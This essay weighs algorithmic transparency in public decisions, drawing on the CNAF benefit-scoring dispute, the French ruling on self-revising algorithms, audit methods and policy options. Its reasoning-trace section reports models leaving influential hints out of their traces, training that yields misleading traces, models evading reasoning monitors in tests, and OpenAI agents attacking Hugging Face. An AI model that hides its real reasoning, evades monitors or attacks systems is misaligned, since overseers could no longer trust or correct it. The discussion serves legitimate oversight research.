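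The Council ruled that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it can't describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. The authority must also understand the processing, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm handled the person's case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision.

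An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, also contains the wording about detailed explanations, and its sponsors gave deep learning as an example of what they wanted to exclude. The ruling doesn't name deep learning. Most language models don't change their own weights while in use, so an authority could validate a fixed version and argue that the model doesn't revise its rules. But the authority would still owe the claimant a detailed explanation, and it probably couldn't give one if it used a large model.

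A case file from the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) lists the ruling among the precedents on algorithms. The Conseil's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) covers a case in which a students' union challenged the secrecy of the algorithms that universities use to sort applications. The Council let universities keep their deliberations confidential, but required them to publish their criteria after each admissions round and say how far they had used algorithms.

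### A score with a human at the end

The French ruling has a large gap, because it covers only decisions an algorithm makes alone. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, uses a statistical model to score 13.8 million households for the risk of overpayment. An inspector then decides whether to investigate, according to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*. The ban on self-revising algorithms therefore wouldn't apply, however much the score influenced the inspector.

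For years, secrecy was the main obstacle. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked for the code under the law on access to public documents. CNAF refused, saying publication would help fraudsters. In December 2022 the commission that oversees such requests said CNAF could withhold the current version but not older ones. CNAF then released versions from 2011 and 2014, with some criteria blacked out. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer with the group, says simulations with the code showed scores rising as households accumulated signs of hardship.

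On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of its new model. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the model as more transparent than the old one. Receiving the minimum-income benefit or the in-work benefit still raises a household's score. CNAF defends this by saying that it recalculates both benefits every quarter from what claimants declare, so errors are more common. The fund hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can see which circumstances raise the score but can't fully check whether the data justify those increases.

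By January, 25 organizations were asking France's highest administrative court to ban the scoring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The group says the national ombudsman has confirmed serious discrimination. Clubic quotes a more cautious finding that the tool could cause indirect discrimination. The case was still open in February 2026.

The French case supports the view that people need reasons to mount a challenge, since the campaigners could attack particular criteria only after they had seen some code. But reasons aren't enough, because even a perfectly readable model would leave other obstacles in place. Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report from the ombudsman, identifies some that people accused of fraud face, including the timing of the finding and the limited effect of their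 comments on the committees that decide.

### Are people's reasons any better?

A caseworker's brain is opaque too. A caseworker swayed by tiredness or an applicant's accent can still give a plausible reason for a refusal, and may sincerely believe it. If the law tolerates this, it seems unfair to hold models to a stricter standard.

An appeal against an official's decision depends on whether the facts and the rules support it, and rarely on what happened in the official's brain. If a caseworker refuses a claim because the household earned 2,100 euros and the limit is 2,000, the claimant can produce a payslip showing 1,900. The reviewer can then correct the decision without finding out why the caseworker misread the form. An appeal body can also question the caseworker, and one caseworker's prejudice affects fewer people than prejudice in a model that scores every household in the country.

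This answer weakens both the objection and the argument against models. If a checkable justification is enough when a person decides, it should also be enough when a model reads the payslip and a published rule compares the income with the limit. The refund agent is an even simpler case. If it wrongly decides that a photo doesn't show a broken lamp, the customer can ask a member of staff to look at the same photo, and nobody needs to know why the model made the mistake.

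A justification written afterwards isn't enough when a complaint depends on what influenced the decision. A household that CNAF selects for investigation can't refute the selection with a payslip, because the score doesn't identify any particular error. A claimant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether a protected characteristic, or something closely related to it, changed the outcome.

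### What tests can establish without an explanation

A single log record doesn't show why a model made a decision, but experts can learn more by rerunning the logged case with one detail changed. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 old benefit applications, changes only the claimant's first language, and finds that the model refuses 80 more of them. The auditor then has strong evidence that language affects the outcome, without knowing anything about the model's internal calculations. This test requires access to the exact version of the model and the original inputs, which good access rules and logs can provide.

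But it finds only the influences somebody thinks to test. If a claimant's postcode matters only for people with two jobs, an auditor who changes one detail at a time would miss this. Rudin also objects to telling people only the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as having $1,000 less debt, because that change may not reflect circumstances the model never considered.

Sometimes people can check a model's answer directly. In 2026, AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems, and some of the proofs were in a form that a small program called a proof checker can verify step by step. The mathematician has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but doesn't have to understand the model that found the proof.

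Ordinary software can check part of a benefits decision in the same way, by recalculating the payment from the household's income and size. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a household is hiding income, and a court that detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. A model's record on past cases can help, but it doesn't establish whether its decision in a particular case is right.

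Another reply is that a good record of authority and effects is enough to assign blame and repair the damage. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a refund, the log shows who deployed it, which version was running and how much the customer is owed. The shop can pay the customer today and leave its supplier to find the cause. This works well for refunds, but someone who loses a month's rent may lose their home before the agency corrects the mistake, and people who don't know that the system wronged them won't ask for a correction. The agency also can't tell how many similar cases to reopen without some idea of the cause.

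### When a readable model costs lives

A patient with a suspicious scan probably cares more about an accurate reading than about the chance to argue with it. Suppose 100 of the people scanned have cancer. If a readable model finds 80 of the cancers and an unreadable one finds 90, a rule requiring the readable model would leave ten more cancers undetected, some of which may be fatal. Doctors often use treatments that no one can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood.

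Rudin disputes that people usually have to make this choice. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box. This is a good answer for tables of records with meaningful entries, like those behind a bail score, but a weaker one for tasks such as reading complaints or letters, which no short list of rules can do.

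High test accuracy can also be misleading. Researchers found that a neural network for chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine, as well as the patient's body. Such a model could fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Another network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals treated them more intensively. Using that prediction to decide who needs intensive care would have been dangerous.

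In both cases, a readable model would have made the problem easier to spot. But thorough testing for the exact use could also have revealed it, and a hospital has to do that testing whether or not it can read the model. If the tests are good and continue after deployment, a large gain in accuracy outweighs a medical model's opacity. This argument is much weaker for bail, because the court can't measure accuracy properly and the defendant has a right to contest the decision.

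### Reasoning traces as a partial view

Many language models write down their reasoning, which seems to give auditors something to examine. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called on developers to preserve this evidence. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), explains why the written reasoning can be informative. In the usual design, a model performs a limited number of steps in sequence for each piece of text it writes. To reason at greater length, it has to write intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for a long calculation. A model may also write out reasoning that it could have done internally, but it does so less dependably.

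Even on a hard task, the trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. If a claimant's nationality had influenced these models as the hints did, most of the traces would have left it out. Newer models may do better or worse.

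Korbak and colleagues warn that traces could become less useful. Training that rewards only correct answers may let traces drift away from readable English. Training that rewards good-looking traces may teach a model to write reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer. New designs may let models reason at length without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well people can monitor a model through its traces, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if the traces became harder to follow during training.

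*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, which another language model can score with little compute. Legibility is whether a person can follow the model's reasoning trace. Coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Neither measure proves that the model used the reasoning in the trace to reach its answer.

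Even when a model states its reasoning openly in its trace, people can disagree about why it acted. OpenAI and its outside reviewers, for example, disagreed about why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Some newer models have also become better at evading monitors that read their reasoning, at least in tests.

The warning about training on traces is also a reason not to use them as official reasons. If a benefits agency had to send each claimant the model's trace, its supplier would have a strong incentive to train the model to write traces that look lawful. This would make the explanations more presentable but deprive investigators of some of their best evidence. For similar reasons, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users. An agency should therefore base its official reasons on facts and rules it can check, and keep the trace for investigations.

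### Reading the calculations directly

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal calculations, so they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

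The researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, a benefits office would be unable to give three out of four claimants an explanation. Korbak and colleagues likewise thought reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents would require further research breakthroughs. For now, these tools can help an expert find a fault or test a suspicion, but an agency can't rely on them to promise each person a full explanation.

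### Four policies for a refund and a benefit

The evidence leaves four broad options. The table applies each to the online shop's refund agent and to a model that helps decide whether someone keeps a benefit.

| Policy | Refund agent | Benefits decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by use: certain decisions are off limits to models that can't give reasons | Probably no ban, because a refund is small and staff can reverse a refusal | The model may not refuse or reduce a benefit by itself |
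| Permissions that shrink as auditability falls | A lower refund limit when the shop can check less | The model may collect documents and suggest an award, but a person makes any decision against the claimant |
| Extra safeguards in place of an explanation | Random checks, and a fresh look by staff on request | Tests for bias, random investigations, and an appeal that starts again from the evidence |
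| No special rule | Consumer law and the payment limits apply as usual | Ordinary appeals and access laws apply, as they did during the long dispute over CNAF's code |

It is reasonable to have no special rule about opacity for the refund agent. The gate already limits each payment and the daily total, and the shop can cheaply give a disappointed customer a second decision. Shrinking the agent's permissions could still be useful when something changes. For example, the shop might allow refunds of up to 200 euros while it knows exactly which model is running and finds few mistakes in its samples. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the limit could fall to 50 euros until staff have checked 500 refunds. If the shop can't tell which version is running, it could restrict the agent to proposing refunds.

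Unlike a fixed ban, such a scale gives suppliers a reason to make their models easier to audit. But there is no accepted measure of auditability, so a supplier could score well by providing long traces that read well but leave out what matters. The shop should therefore tie its limits to things it can verify, such as a fixed model version, complete logs and the error rate in a random sample.

For benefits, ordinary law has been too slow, as the dispute over CNAF's code shows. A ban on models refusing or reducing benefits on their own is justified where the agency can't support the decision with checkable facts and rules. An agency could still use a language model to read letters and extract an income figure, if the claimant can correct the figure and a published rule then decides the claim. Letting the model approve claims is less risky, but a claimant who is overpaid may have to repay the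 money later.

A ban doesn't deal with scores that only select people for investigation, so those need extra safeguards. CNAF's own ethics group discussed random checks in November 2025. According to the meeting notes (Cnaf, 2025), a debate about these checks will be hard to avoid, and the inspector's freedom to depart from the score is central. Random checks would show whether the score is worth using. If inspectors found overpayments in 20 per cent of households selected by the model and 18 per cent of those chosen at random, the fund would have little reason to keep targeting people on low incomes. If the figures were 20 and 4 per cent, it would have a much better case, but it would still have to show that the targeting was fair.

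Both the ban and the safeguards depend on whether the official really makes the decision. A ticked box doesn't establish this, and there is reason to doubt that it means much, since most testers in the Claude Code study approved a plainly dangerous command. The agency could occasionally give officials a file with a deliberately wrong recommendation and count how many notice. If nearly all of them accept the recommendation, the agency should treat the model as the decision-maker and apply the ban.
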